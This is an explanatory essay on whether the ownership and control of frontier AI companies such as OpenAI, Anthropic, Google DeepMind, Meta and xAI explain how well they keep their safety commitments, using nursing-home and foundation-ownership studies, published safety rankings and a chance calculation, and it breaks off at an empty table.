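# Does corporate structure explain why some AI companies keep their safety commitments better than others?

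## Who owns and controls the companies that build frontier AI?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day, such as those that run ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. A few companies build these models, and since 2023 they have made similar public promises to test models for dangerous abilities before release, guard them against theft, publish the test results and, in some cases, hold a model back. The companies differ more in who controls them. A charity controls OpenAI. A trust with no financial stake elects most of Anthropic's directors. Google DeepMind is part of Alphabet, an ordinary publicly traded corporation.

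It is debatable whether those differences affect which promises the companies keep. In *Public Good or Private Gain?*, Lévesque (2026) compares Google, OpenAI and Anthropic and points out that all three describe their missions in nearly the same words, as a benefit to humanity. She concludes that their structures matter little because the companies "all ultimately move to the beat of the market". Testing that claim requires knowing who can decide what inside each company and defining what counts as keeping a promise.

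### Boards, shares and votes

A company's board of directors hires and dismisses the chief executive, approves the largest decisions and oversees the rest, but does not run the business from day to day. Shareholders normally elect the directors, with one vote for each share, so whoever holds most of the votes can usually choose the board and, through it, the chief executive. This control is indirect. Anthropic's trust, for example, can elect and remove directors but, according to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*, has no direct power to dismiss the chief executive, Dario Amodei.

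Special voting shares let founders control a company without owning most of it. If a founder keeps 10 of a company's 100 shares, each with ten votes, and the other 90 carry one vote each, the founder casts 100 of the 190 votes, about 53%, while owning a tenth of the company. Alphabet and Meta both have ten-vote shares, which give their founders control through voting power well above their share of ownership. Anthropic has taken the idea further with a single share that earns no profits but carries 50.1% of the votes on general matters, which its seven co-founders hold through a joint company. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) traces the design to earlier founder-controlled companies and to the New York Times.

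Stock exchanges call a company "controlled" when one person or group holds more than half of the votes for directors. Nasdaq excuses controlled companies from some of its rules, including the requirement that most directors be independent. Anthropic claims this status in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document an American company files before selling shares to the public.

### Forms that are meant to protect a mission

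Most large companies are ordinary for-profit corporations. A public benefit corporation, or PBC, is also a for-profit company with shareholders, but its directors must weigh the shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose and the interests of the people the company affects. Anthropic is a PBC whose stated purpose is the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. Anthropic acknowledged in *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* that the PBC form permits directors to consider the public's interests but does not make them directly accountable to the public.

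Nonprofit control puts a charity in charge of a for-profit company. The charity has no shareholders, and its board usually fills its own vacancies. At OpenAI, the charity is the OpenAI Foundation and the company is OpenAI Group, a PBC. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the Foundation appoints every director of OpenAI Group and can replace them. It does so through special rights, since its stake was only 26% after the October 2025 restructuring, according to Ámbito's *Microsoft generó u$s10.000 millones con OpenAI en un trimestre*. That stake still makes the Foundation the largest American charity, according to a New York Times report relayed in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). State attorneys general supervise charities, so those of California and Delaware were involved in the restructuring.

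A purpose trust does a similar job by a different legal route. It holds property for an aim, whereas an ordinary trust holds it for named people. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is a purpose trust under Delaware law, and its key asset is one share with the right to elect a majority of the board. The trust has five seats for trustees, and existing trustees choose new ones in consultation with the company. Anthropic states that trustees have no financial stake in the company. The bodies at the top of both OpenAI and Anthropic therefore largely pick their own successors, which shields them from investors but also means that no outside electorate can vote them out.

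An internal division has none of these structures. It is a lab inside a bigger company, with no shareholders of its own, and its head answers to the parent's chief executive. The parent may set up a safety committee for the lab and may also close it.

### Seven companies compared

The table is current as of early December 2026. "Most votes" refers to general shareholder votes, which do not decide the board seats that Anthropic's trust fills.

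| Company | Legal form | Who elects the board | Who holds most votes | Shares on a stock exchange | Changes of form since 2015 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | PBC under a nonprofit | The OpenAI Foundation appoints all directors | The Foundation, through special rights | No, and none expected before 2027 | 2015: nonprofit. 2019: capped-profit company under the nonprofit. October 2025: PBC under the nonprofit |
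| Anthropic | PBC with a purpose trust | The trust elects four of seven; Class F and Class A holders elect three | The seven co-founders, with 50.1% | Yes, since 19 November 2026 | 2021: start of the company. 2023: trust. November 2026: founders' share and public listing |
| Google DeepMind | Part of Alphabet, an ordinary for-profit corporation | Alphabet's shareholders elect Alphabet's board | Larry Page and Sergey Brin, Google's founders | Yes, through Alphabet | 2015: Alphabet became Google's parent. 2023: Google merged DeepMind with its Brain team |
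| Meta | Ordinary for-profit corporation; the AI lab is a division | Meta's shareholders | Mark Zuckerberg | Yes, since 2012 | No change of legal form. 2025: Meta grouped its AI teams as Meta Superintelligence Labs |
| Microsoft | Ordinary for-profit corporation; the AI lab is a division | Microsoft's shareholders | No majority holder | Yes, since 1986 | None |
| Amazon | Ordinary for-profit corporation; the AI lab is a division | Amazon's shareholders | No majority holder | Yes, since 1997 | None |
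| xAI | Division of SpaceX | SpaceX's shareholders | Elon Musk | Yes, through SpaceX, since June 2026 | 2023: PBC. 2024: end of PBC status. 2025: merger with X. 2026: part of SpaceX |

OpenAI has changed form twice since its founding. OpenAI's *Built to benefit everyone* dates the nonprofit to 2015 and the for-profit business to 2019. The 2019 company capped what investors could earn, and anything above the cap was to go to the nonprofit. The 2025 restructuring removed the cap and left the nonprofit in control.

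Anthropic's Class A shares began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026 under the symbol ANT, and the offering closed the next day, with 1.127 billion shares sold at $83 each (Anthropic, 2026). Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO raises $107.3 billion to top SpaceX’s record debut* calls this the first listing by a frontier AI lab, which is true only if we count labs that list by themselves. Investors could already buy into Google DeepMind and Meta's lab through their parent companies, and into xAI through SpaceX, which went public in June, as CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) notes.

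The listing also took away outside investors' power to fill one seat on Anthropic's board. Until then, common shareholders had chosen Dario and Daniela Amodei, investors with voting preferred shares had chosen Yasmin Razavi, and the trust had filled three of its four seats, with the fourth vacant, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), an October post on the forum LessWrong. The trust keeps its four seats, and holders of Class F and Class A shares now fill the other three together, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. The founders' Class F share carries 50.1% of that vote, so they can decide all three seats alone. Public holders can outvote neither the founders nor the trust, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026).

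Neither Google DeepMind nor Meta's lab has an independent board with a duty to the public. The boards of Alphabet and Meta oversee them, and at both companies the founders' votes decide board elections and AI is one business among several. Microsoft and Amazon also lack a public-interest board, but no founder controls them, so their shareholders could in principle replace the directors. Big listed companies therefore make a poor single category for comparison with OpenAI or Anthropic.

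The record for xAI is harder to follow. In 2025 OpenAI named xAI as a lab that was already a PBC when explaining why its own for-profit arm would become one. CNBC reported in August 2025 that xAI had given up the status by May 2024. PitchBook's *The S-1 Expected to Price AI* (2026) describes xAI as a division of SpaceX, and The Straits Times reports that SpaceX's listing concentrated power with Musk. In about three years, xAI has therefore gone from a PBC to a unit of a listed group controlled by Musk.

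The companies in the table also own stakes in one another. Microsoft builds its own AI models and is a large shareholder in OpenAI, where it first invested in 2019. Infobae's *Microsoft recibió USD 10.000 millones de OpenAI en un trimestre* (2026) reports that its stake was about 27% after the 2025 restructuring, 25% in June 2026 and 24% in September. In the quarter that ended in September, Microsoft took in $10 billion from its dealings with OpenAI, almost 11% of its sales. It appoints none of OpenAI's directors. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Stock Jumps 38% In Nasdaq Debut After Record $107.3B IPO* reports that Amazon and Google hold 14.7% and 13.7% of Anthropic, in Class N shares that normally carry no vote. Microsoft also bought Class N shares in November.

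None of these stakes gives a rival formal control. They may still give influence, and votes are a bad guide to how much. Trading Center's *Azioni Anthropic, raccolta da 119,5 miliardi e controllo separato* points out that 100 voting shares don't by themselves give a small investor more sway than an industrial partner with none, because contracts and size also count.

### What the companies have promised

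Here, a safety commitment means a public promise by an AI developer about testing, safeguards, disclosure or restraint, whether or not a law enforces it. These promises come from three main sources.

In July 2023 the White House announced voluntary commitments from seven companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Among other things, they pledged to have people inside and outside the company test the security of new AI systems before release. xAI, which Musk had announced only that month, was not one of the seven.

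At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, the British and South Korean governments gathered further-reaching pledges from sixteen companies, including all seven in the table. Each company agreed to define the level at which a model's risks would become intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below that level. Each also agreed to publish a framework explaining how it would meet these commitments.

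A frontier safety framework is a developer's own policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do when a model reaches them. OpenAI first published its version, the Preparedness Framework, in December 2023. Under the April 2025 version, a model that reaches the "High" level in an area such as cyberattacks must have adequate safeguards before OpenAI releases it. OpenAI wrote the rule, runs the tests and decides whether the safeguards are adequate, so a framework depends heavily on who is in charge of the company.

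### Breaking a promise and changing it

A company can fail to deliver what it once promised either by breaching a commitment or by revising it first. For example, a developer's policy might give outside testers four weeks with every new model. If the developer gives them three days and then releases the model, it has breached the policy. If it first rewrites the policy to offer "appropriate" time and then gives them three days, it has revised its commitment without breaking it. The testers get three days in both cases, but a count of broken promises would include only the breach.

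A company can revise a safety commitment without weakening it, for example by dropping a test because a better one exists or because the old one measured the wrong thing. But it matters who can approve the change and whether anyone outside management can block it.

A related distinction is between adherence, which is whether a company did what its commitment required, and ambition, which is how much the commitment required. A developer that promises only to "consider" outside testing can adhere perfectly while doing almost nothing, whereas one that promises to halt training under certain conditions runs a much greater risk of falling short. Companies can rank well for ambitious promises they don't keep if a ranking mixes the two, or for promising little if it measures only adherence.

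Vague promises are hard to assess on either measure. On the day Anthropic's shares began trading, Dario Amodei pledged that "we will pace the training and deployment of AI systems" for as long as it takes to be confident that they are safe and will stay under human control, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. The stated intent is about as ambitious as any in the industry, but the pledge sets no test, threshold or date, and Anthropic itself decides whether it is confident, so an outsider would struggle to show that the company had broken it.

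## Why might ownership and control affect whether a company keeps its promises?

A safety commitment is tested when it conflicts with something the company wants, such as a release date or a new round of investment, and someone inside the company has to decide whether to keep it. Ownership and control could influence that decision through the power to dismiss the chief executive, the duties of directors, the threat of lawsuits, dependence on investors and the flow of information to the board. Each of these suggests a prediction about AI developers that can be checked against their record.

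### The power to dismiss the chief executive

A chief executive who expects to lose the job over a broken commitment has a strong reason to keep it. The OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's trust can choose directors who would dismiss a chief executive for this, whereas Mark Zuckerberg at Meta and Elon Musk at SpaceX, xAI's parent, have enough votes to keep their jobs. If the threat of dismissal matters, OpenAI and Anthropic should keep their commitments better than Meta and xAI, especially when doing so is expensive.

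The threat of removal helps only if the people who can carry it out care about the commitment. Alphabet's founders could replace its board, but nothing obliges them to do so over a skipped safety test. Investors who control a board might even remove a chief executive for delaying a profitable model.

A credible threat of dismissal works without being carried out, so a lack of dismissals doesn't count against this explanation. A serious breach of a safety commitment that the board knew about and let pass would be better evidence against it. Having to reinstate a dismissed chief executive would also count, because managers would learn that the board's formal power is weaker than it looks.

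### Directors' duties and the right to sue

Courts rarely second-guess the business decisions of an ordinary American corporation's directors, so Alphabet's board could lawfully delay a model on the grounds that an accident would hurt the company. The extra duties of a PBC's or a charity's directors therefore matter most when a commitment costs money and brings the company no plausible gain. If those duties affect behavior, PBCs and ordinary corporations should act alike on cheap commitments, such as publishing a framework, but PBCs should more often keep expensive ones, such as holding back a model. If PBCs drop expensive commitments just as readily, the duties have little effect. Studies of PBCs offer direct evidence on whether they do.

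Even a strict duty to a company's purpose does not bind its board to any particular promise. The board could sincerely conclude that breaking a commitment serves humanity, for example because a less careful rival would otherwise take the lead.

A duty also needs someone who can enforce it. In Delaware, shareholders with a large enough stake can sue a PBC's directors for failing to balance the interests they must weigh, but members of the public can't. State attorneys general can act against a charity that neglects its purpose. Danish donors can also sue, according to *The Anatomy of Nonprofit Control of Business Enterprise* (Eldar and Ørberg, 2026). The paper leaves open whether American law gives the same right to Musk, an early OpenAI donor who sued the company in 2024.

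If the threat of lawsuits makes companies keep their commitments, companies with more potential plaintiffs should break fewer of them. They may also write vaguer ones, since a lawyer worried about a lawsuit will prefer "we aim to" to "we will". A company could therefore keep its commitments well but make less ambitious ones. Repeated open breaches by a company with many potential plaintiffs, with no lawsuit and no change in conduct, would be evidence against this explanation.

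### Dependence on outside money

Voting control can matter much less when a company can't survive without a particular investor. Eldar and Ørberg's main example is OpenAI before its 2025 restructuring. Microsoft held a 49% economic stake in the for-profit company but didn't control the nonprofit's board. When that board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, Microsoft's leverage went beyond its investment because it could build a competing business and hire OpenAI's staff. Eldar and Ørberg argue that this forced the nonprofit to reinstate him. OpenAI's employees also threatened to leave, so the episode doesn't show how much influence Microsoft had on its own, but it shows that a formally independent board can be forced to back down by people who control what the company needs.

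If dependence on investors affects whether companies keep their commitments, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft should find it easier to hold back a model than OpenAI or Anthropic. The first three can pay for much of their AI work from the profits of other businesses, while OpenAI and Anthropic have needed enormous sums from outside. Ranking companies by who can dismiss the chief executive would suggest nearly the opposite order, at least for Meta. If dependence on investors matters, commitments should also weaken around fundraising rounds. It would count against this explanation if OpenAI and Anthropic kept expensive commitments while they were raising money and self-funding companies broke theirs.

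### What the overseers know

Directors and trustees can't object to a skipped test they never hear about. Directors meet a few times a year and rely heavily on management for information, and at an AI company the evidence about a model comes mostly from employees who ultimately report to the chief executive. Companies are therefore likely to keep their promises better when testers can take results directly to the board and the board can hire its own experts. This explanation would be weaker if well-informed boards let breaches pass, or if companies with poorly informed boards kept their promises.

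These routes depend on one another. The power to dismiss executives achieves little without information, and both achieve little if an investor can make dismissal unaffordable. A company whose structure looks strong on paper could therefore still fail to keep its promises because of a single gap.

*Purpose and Nonprofit Enterprise* (Hwang and Lund, 2025) offers a rival view, that a sincere purpose can substitute for shareholder control by giving managers direction and motivating employees. Nonprofits have no shareholders to make proposals or inspect the books, so standard theory predicts that managers of the companies they control will serve themselves, yet many of these companies do well. The paper opens with Anthropic as an example. If this view is right, a company's purpose and the people it attracts may matter more than who can remove whom, and a company could start behaving worse without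 any change in its legal structure.

### Contract failure

The legal scholar Henry Hansmann made the best-known argument that the nonprofit form makes an organisation more trustworthy. He published it in 1980 to explain why nonprofits run so many hospitals, nursing homes and colleges. He called the underlying problem contract failure, meaning that buyers can't tell whether they are getting what they paid for.

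Suppose a nursing home charges a family $300 a day and could save $30 by leaving a nurse off the night shift. The family visits in the afternoon and wouldn't know. The owner of a for-profit home can keep the $30. A nonprofit home may also earn a surplus, but it can't distribute that money to the people who control it, a rule Hansmann called the nondistribution constraint. Its manager therefore gains less from cutting the shift. Families who understand this may choose the nonprofit even though they can't inspect either home at night.

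AI safety easily meets the condition that buyers can't judge quality. A customer can see whether a model writes good code but not whether the developer properly tested its ability to help make biological weapons. However, Hansmann's argument also depends on buyers wanting the hidden quality and choosing a supplier to get it. If a model helps a stranger build a weapon, most of the victims will be people who bought nothing from the developer. Customers have little reason to pay extra to prevent this kind of harm, which economists call an externality, so the market won't reward a trustworthy developer as it might reward a trustworthy nursing home. Customers do want some of the same safeguards as the public, as when a bank worries about a model leaking its data, but their interests overlap least on the catastrophic risks that safety frameworks mainly address.

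Donors fit the theory better than customers do. In *Another Theory of Nonprofit Corporations*, Ellman (1982) argued that contract failure makes sense only for donors, who pay for benefits to other people and struggle to check that those people receive them. This describes OpenAI's early backers well, since they gave money to a charity for humanity's benefit and its nonprofit form offered them some assurance about how it would use the money. But investors later replaced donors as OpenAI's main source of funds.

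The ban on distributing profit is also much narrower at AI developers than in Hansmann's examples. It binds the OpenAI Foundation, but OpenAI Group can pay profits to its shareholders, and so can Anthropic. Employees of both companies hold shares, so the people who run safety tests and set release dates may gain from an early release. The people without a financial stake are a level or two above them.

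Some scholars doubt that even a complete ban on paying out profit would help. According to *Rethinking the contract-failure theory* (2026), a nonprofit manager who can't keep the money saved by lowering quality still benefits because poor quality takes less effort. Untrustworthy suppliers can also adopt the nonprofit form as easily as trustworthy ones, so the form is a poor sign of trustworthiness. At an AI lab, avoiding effort is probably a minor temptation compared with fame and influence, which people can still gain by being first even if the lab can't pay out profit.

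### Evidence from nursing homes

Nursing homes are a good test of whether ownership affects hidden quality, because thousands of them do similar work under different owners and inspectors record the results. In 2009, Comondore and colleagues published a meta-analysis in the BMJ of 82 studies comparing for-profit and nonprofit homes. They used a random-effects model, which allows the true difference to vary from study to study.

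*Observational Evidence of For-Profit Delivery and Inferior Nursing Home Care*, a 2016 article in PLOS Medicine, reports that nonprofit homes had about 11% more or better-qualified staff than for-profit homes (ratio 1.11, 95% confidence interval 1.07 to 1.14). Their residents had about 9% fewer pressure ulcers, the sores that develop when staff leave someone in one position for too long (ratio 0.91, interval 0.83 to 0.98). Nonprofits also seemed to use physical restraints less and to have fewer violations at inspections, but both intervals included no difference. In 40 of the 82 studies, every statistically significant result favoured nonprofits, and in three, every one favoured for-profits. The remaining studies had less consistent results.

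The nonprofit advantage in these data is therefore modest, and it is hard to say how much of it ownership causes. Nonprofit homes may attract different residents or have more money. Geraedts, Harrington and colleagues (2015), in *Trade-off Between Quality, Price, and Profit Orientation in Germany's Nursing Homes*, studied the official quality audits of all 10,168 German homes and found that for-profits did worse in five of six categories but also charged about 10% less. The lower prices may explain some of the difference in quality.

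*Owner Incentives and Performance in Healthcare* (Gupta, Howell and colleagues, 2024) used a stronger design to study what happens when private-equity firms buy nursing homes. These firms buy companies with investors' money and a lot of debt, and usually aim to sell them within a few years. The study used patient records from Medicare, the American public health insurance for older people. The data covered 2000 to 2017, according to Tradeoffs' *Private Equity's Impact on Nursing Home Quality* (2021).

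An earlier version of the study, *Does Private Equity Investment in Healthcare Benefit Patients?* (2021), explains the method. The researchers compared the same homes before and after a buyout and used other homes to account for general trends. This removes any fixed difference between homes that private equity bought and homes that it didn't. But homes also took in healthier patients after a buyout, which could hide a decline in care. To correct for this, the researchers used the distance between patients and homes. People tend to choose a nearby home whoever owns it, so distance affects where they go but shouldn't depend on how ill they are.

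With that correction, private-equity ownership raised mortality by 11%, or about 11 extra deaths for every 100 that would otherwise have occurred. Staffing and compliance with care standards also fell, which helps to explain the deaths. The estimate applies to patients whose choice of home depended on distance, and Gupta and colleagues conclude that the harm fell on a subset of patients. After a buyout, the homes' interest payments rose by about 325% and their lease payments by 75%, according to the 2021 version of the paper as quoted by the Private Equity Stakeholder Project, a group that campaigns against abuses in the industry.

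Unlike the BMJ comparison, this study is largely about a change of owner within the same legal form, because most nursing homes are already for-profit. It is good evidence that an owner's incentives can affect quality that customers can't see, but much weaker evidence on whether becoming a nonprofit would improve that quality. For an AI company, it suggests asking who the investors are, how soon they want their money back and how much the company owes, as well as whether the company is a PBC.

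### Evidence from companies that foundations own

Nursing homes are small and local. The best evidence on large companies under nonprofit control comes from northern Europe, especially Denmark, where roughly 1,400 foundations own businesses. The most famous example is the drug maker Novo Nordisk. In 2016 the nonprofit Novo Nordisk Foundation owned 24.9% of the company's shares and held 75.1% of its votes, according to Medical Xpress (2016). The OpenAI Foundation similarly has a minority stake and controls the board.

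*Industrial foundations as long-term owners* (Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues, 2018) compared Danish companies owned by foundations with companies under other kinds of owner. The foundations kept their stakes for longer, and their companies borrowed less, replaced managers less often and survived longer. These companies also scored higher on an index of long-term behaviour in finance, investment and employment. A longer horizon could help a company keep its promises, because a company that expects to be around in thirty years has more reputation to lose.

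The low turnover of managers may reflect patience, or it may mean that foundations are slow to dismiss bad chief executives, which would weaken the threat that is supposed to keep managers honest. Founders usually hand a company to a foundation after it has succeeded, so some of the stability in Thomsen's findings may predate the foundation's ownership. Thomsen also holds a professorship named after the Novo Nordisk Foundation, according to Copenhagen Business School's *Steen Thomsen*. That doesn't make his findings wrong, but independent replication would be valuable. *Foundation Ownership and Firm Performance* (2023), a wider review of research from Europe and the United States, reaches a favourable conclusion about foundation ownership but warns that it needs good governance "that cannot be taken for granted".

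Eldar and Ørberg raise a more basic objection to comparing OpenAI with Novo Nordisk. They distinguish nonprofits that control a company to earn money for charity from those that control it to make the business itself serve a social mission. Novo Nordisk's foundation is the first kind. It wants dividends to pay for medical research and other causes, and the other shareholders also want profits, so they rarely disagree about the company's aim. OpenAI's nonprofit before 2025 was the second kind, since it was supposed to restrain the business when profit and safety conflicted. The Danish evidence mostly concerns cases without such a conflict, so Novo Nordisk's success is poor evidence that a nonprofit owner will make a company give up profits to keep a safety promise.

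Eldar and Ørberg add that OpenAI's restructuring appears to move it towards the Novo Nordisk model, with the Foundation spending its share of the profits on charitable work such as disease research. If so, the Danish comparison fits OpenAI better than before, but only because the Foundation now has more reason to want OpenAI to make money.

### What carries over to AI developers

The idea from the nursing-home studies that applies best to AI companies is that owners' incentives affect quality that outsiders can't see, particularly when cutting it saves money. The sizes of the effects don't apply, because the studies measured staffing, sores and deaths rather than whether homes did what they promised. A home could keep every promise it made and still provide poor care. Harm is also common enough in nursing homes for researchers to count it, while the worst outcomes that AI developers promise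 to prevent may happen once or never.

Frontier AI developers also need far more capital than nursing homes or Danish foundation-owned companies. The Danish companies tend to borrow cautiously and grow at a pace they can afford, while frontier developers are doing the opposite, as Anthropic's record listing shows. A developer that was as cautious would probably fall behind competitors, so the stability Thomsen found may not be available to a company at the frontier. Private equity is an imperfect parallel as well, because its buyouts load a company with debt and cut costs, while investors in AI mostly want fast growth and are more likely to put pressure on release dates than on staffing.

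Speed also weakens oversight. Foundations have decades to correct a bad appointment, but an AI company may have to decide within weeks whether a model's safeguards are good enough. If its board hears of a problem only at the next quarterly meeting, the model may already have been released.

Finally, there are too few AI companies to repeat the nursing-home comparison. If companies under one legal form kept 60% of their commitments and companies under another kept 67%, the relative gap would be about as large as the rise in deaths that Gupta and colleagues found. A standard test would need more than 700 commitments in each group to detect that gap four times out of five, even if the commitments were all independent of one another. Seven companies have made far fewer commitments that anyone can check, and these aren't independent, because the same few executives decide on all the commitments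 at each company. Comparing the companies' records can therefore reliably reveal only a very large difference between legal forms.

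## Do the companies' adherence scores line up with their structures?

Several groups have scored AI companies on their safety commitments or something similar, and OpenAI and Anthropic usually rank near the top. They are also the two leading developers with a structure designed to protect a mission. Whether that match is meaningful depends on what each group measured and how likely it is to occur by chance among so few companies.

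### Scores for the White House commitments

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to measuring adherence. It scores the sixteen companies that signed the White House commitments, including the seven that signed in July 2023. All sixteen made essentially the same eight promises, so a company couldn't score well just by promising little.

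The researchers drew 30 yes-or-no indicators from the wording of the commitments. For instance, the commitment on societal risks became four indicators, on trust and safety teams, safety research, privacy and children. A company earned a point if documents it had published by 31 December 2024 showed that it did what the indicator described. The researchers ignored press reports and leaks. Two researchers separately scored all 480 company-indicator pairs, and the whole team settled the disagreements.

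OpenAI earned 25 of the 30 points (83%), Anthropic 24 (80%), Google 23 (77%), Microsoft 22 (73%), and Amazon and Meta 20 each (67%). Inflection, a small chatbot developer, earned 11 (37%), the lowest score among the July 2023 signatories. The average for all sixteen companies was 53%, and Apple came last with 13%. Nobody appears to have scored the companies again with later evidence, so these scores predate OpenAI's restructuring and Anthropic's stock market listing.

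### The AI Safety Index

The most prominent ranking from 2026 is the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. Its July edition covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six domains, with evidence up to 3 June. Seven outside experts graded the companies, though not every expert graded every domain, and the institute averaged the grades on a scale where an A is 4.0 and an F is 0. Anthropic scored 2.66, OpenAI 2.28, Google DeepMind 2.01 and Meta 1.32. The other five, including xAI, scored below 1. As eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) points out, the scores are not a certification of how safely any particular model behaves in use.

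The index measures more than adherence. Its domains also cover how models perform on safety benchmarks, how good each company's framework is, what safety research it publishes, how it treats whistleblowers and how much it discloses. One indicator in the governance domain grades the company's legal structure, so using the index to test the effect of structure is partly circular. Averaging the published letter grades for the other five domains gives about 2.5 for Anthropic, 2.1 for OpenAI and 2.0 for Google DeepMind. The companies therefore rank in the same order without the governance domain, although OpenAI and Google DeepMind are close.

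The reviewers also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause development if their models became too dangerous, as Axios reported in *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). Anthropic still received the highest grade of the nine for its safety framework, a B-. The grade mostly reflects how detailed the framework was in June 2026, and only partly whether Anthropic had kept the promises in earlier versions.

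Two companies with public-interest structures and two founder-controlled corporations all retreated from this pledge, mostly by revising it rather than breaking it. If the duties of a PBC or a charity made a difference, it should have shown in a pledge this demanding.

The rankings have also moved in ways that legal form can't explain. *It's 'kind of jarring'* (Kulp, 2025) gives the winter 2025 order as Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI, Z.ai, Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba. By the summer of 2026, Meta had published a more detailed framework and risen from sixth to fourth, without changing its legal form. Over the same period, xAI fell from fourth to seventh. SpaceX bought it in February 2026, but xAI had given up its PBC status almost two years earlier.

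### The Seoul commitments

The promise that companies made in Seoul in May 2024 to publish a safety framework is easier to check, because it had a deadline. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* reports that all sixteen signatories agreed to publish before the next summit, which France hosted in February 2025. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog nonprofit, tracked the signatories and concluded that most of them, including Meta, Mistral and xAI, had not kept every part of the promise. It also found strengths in the policies of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, which addressed risks such as biological weapons and deceptive models (The Midas Project, 2025). Because it also assesses the quality of the policies, even this tracker doesn't measure adherence alone.

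The simplest check is whether a company has published a framework at all. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, lists twelve developers that have. Ten of them were among the original sixteen signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI. The other six signatories are IBM, Inflection, Mistral, Samsung, Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute and Z.ai, then called Zhipu. Since the seven leading American-owned developers all published a framework eventually, this check can't show whether structure made a difference among them.

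The Future of Life Institute's index also records how far each company has implemented its framework. It lists Anthropic and Meta as having substantially implemented theirs, and OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI as still in progress. Z.ai and Mistral signed the Seoul commitments but had published no framework. This indicator is closer to a measure of adherence than the overall grade is, and founder-controlled Meta ranks above OpenAI on it. The evidence is weak, though, because it relies partly on the companies' own survey responses.

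### Measures of ambition and disclosure

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), at the nonprofit SaferAI, scored how much companies have promised and how clearly, which is easy to confuse with adherence. They rated twelve published frameworks against 65 weighted criteria borrowed from risk management in other high-risk industries. A company that combined the best element of every framework would score only 51%, almost three times the median. The Future of Life Institute based its safety framework scores on SaferAI's indicators and evidence, so agreement between the two isn't independent confirmation.

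The Foundation Model Transparency Index measures only what developers disclose, for example about their training data, computing power and risks. Stanford (2025) has scored six companies in every edition, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Among the six, Meta ranked first and OpenAI second in 2023. By 2025, AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, had risen to first, while OpenAI had fallen to fifth and Meta to last. Both fell even though OpenAI remained under the control of the same nonprofit and Meta under the same founder.

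### Scores and structures side by side

The table pairs each score with the company's structure at the cutoff date for that score's evidence. OpenAI is the only company in the table that appears in both rankings and changed structure between them.

| Company | Structure, December 2024 | White House score (Wang and colleagues) | Structure, June 2026 | Safety index score (Future of Life Institute) |
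| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | Capped-profit company under a nonprofit | 83% | PBC under a nonprofit | 2.28 |
| Anthropic | PBC with a purpose trust | 80% | PBC with a purpose trust | 2.66 |
| Google DeepMind | Part of Alphabet, founder-controlled | 77% (Google) | Part of Alphabet, founder-controlled | 2.01 |
| Microsoft | Listed corporation, no controlling holder | 73% | Listed corporation, no controlling holder | Not scored |
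| Amazon | Listed corporation, no controlling holder | 67% | Listed corporation, no controlling holder | Not scored |
| Meta | Listed corporation, founder-controlled | 67% | Listed corporation, founder-controlled | 1.32 |
| Inflection | PBC | 37% | PBC | Not scored |
| xAI | Private for-profit company, formerly a PBC | Not a signatory | Part of SpaceX | 0.65 |
| Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral | For-profit companies | Not signatories | For-profit companies | 0.88, 0.87, 0.47, 0.33 |

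OpenAI and Anthropic take the top two places in both rankings, and Google comes third. In the safety index, Google is 0.27 points behind OpenAI but 0.69 ahead of Meta, even though founders control both Meta and Google's parent. The top three companies in the index are less alike legally than Google and Meta are.

### What chance alone would produce

OpenAI and Anthropic took the top two places for adherence among the seven companies that signed the White House commitments in July 2023. With so few companies, the sensible test is how often chance would produce a ranking at least this favourable to public-interest structures. If structure had no effect on adherence and the two companies were equally likely to take any two of the seven places, there would be 7 × 6 ÷ 2 = 21 possible pairs of places. Only one pair is first and second, so chance would put both companies on top 1 time in 21, or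 4.8%.

Now suppose a third company with a public-interest structure finishes last. Adding the three places gives a rank sum of 1 + 2 + 7 = 10, and a low sum means that the group did well. Three companies can occupy seven places in 35 ways, and 11 of those give a sum of 10 or less:

- a sum of 6: places 1, 2 and 3
- a sum of 7: places 1, 2 and 4
- a sum of 8: places 1, 2 and 5, or 1, 3 and 4
- a sum of 9: places 1, 2 and 6, or 1, 3 and 5, or 2, 3 and 4
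- a sum of 10: places 1, 2 and 7, or 1, 3 and 6, or 1, 4 and 5, or 2, 3 and 5

Inflection, which came last of the seven companies, was also a PBC. Counting it raises the probability of getting a result at least this good by chance from 4.8% to 31%, so the scores would be no evidence that structure matters. There is a case for leaving it out, because Microsoft hired most of its staff in March 2024 and it had largely stopped competing at the frontier, but the result depends on that choice. xAI was also a PBC for about a year, but it is not one of the seven because it never signed the White House commitments.

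Repeating the calculation with the other rankings gives the following chances. Where companies tie, they share the average of the places they occupy.

| Ranking | Companies | Places of public-interest companies | Chance of a result at least this good |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
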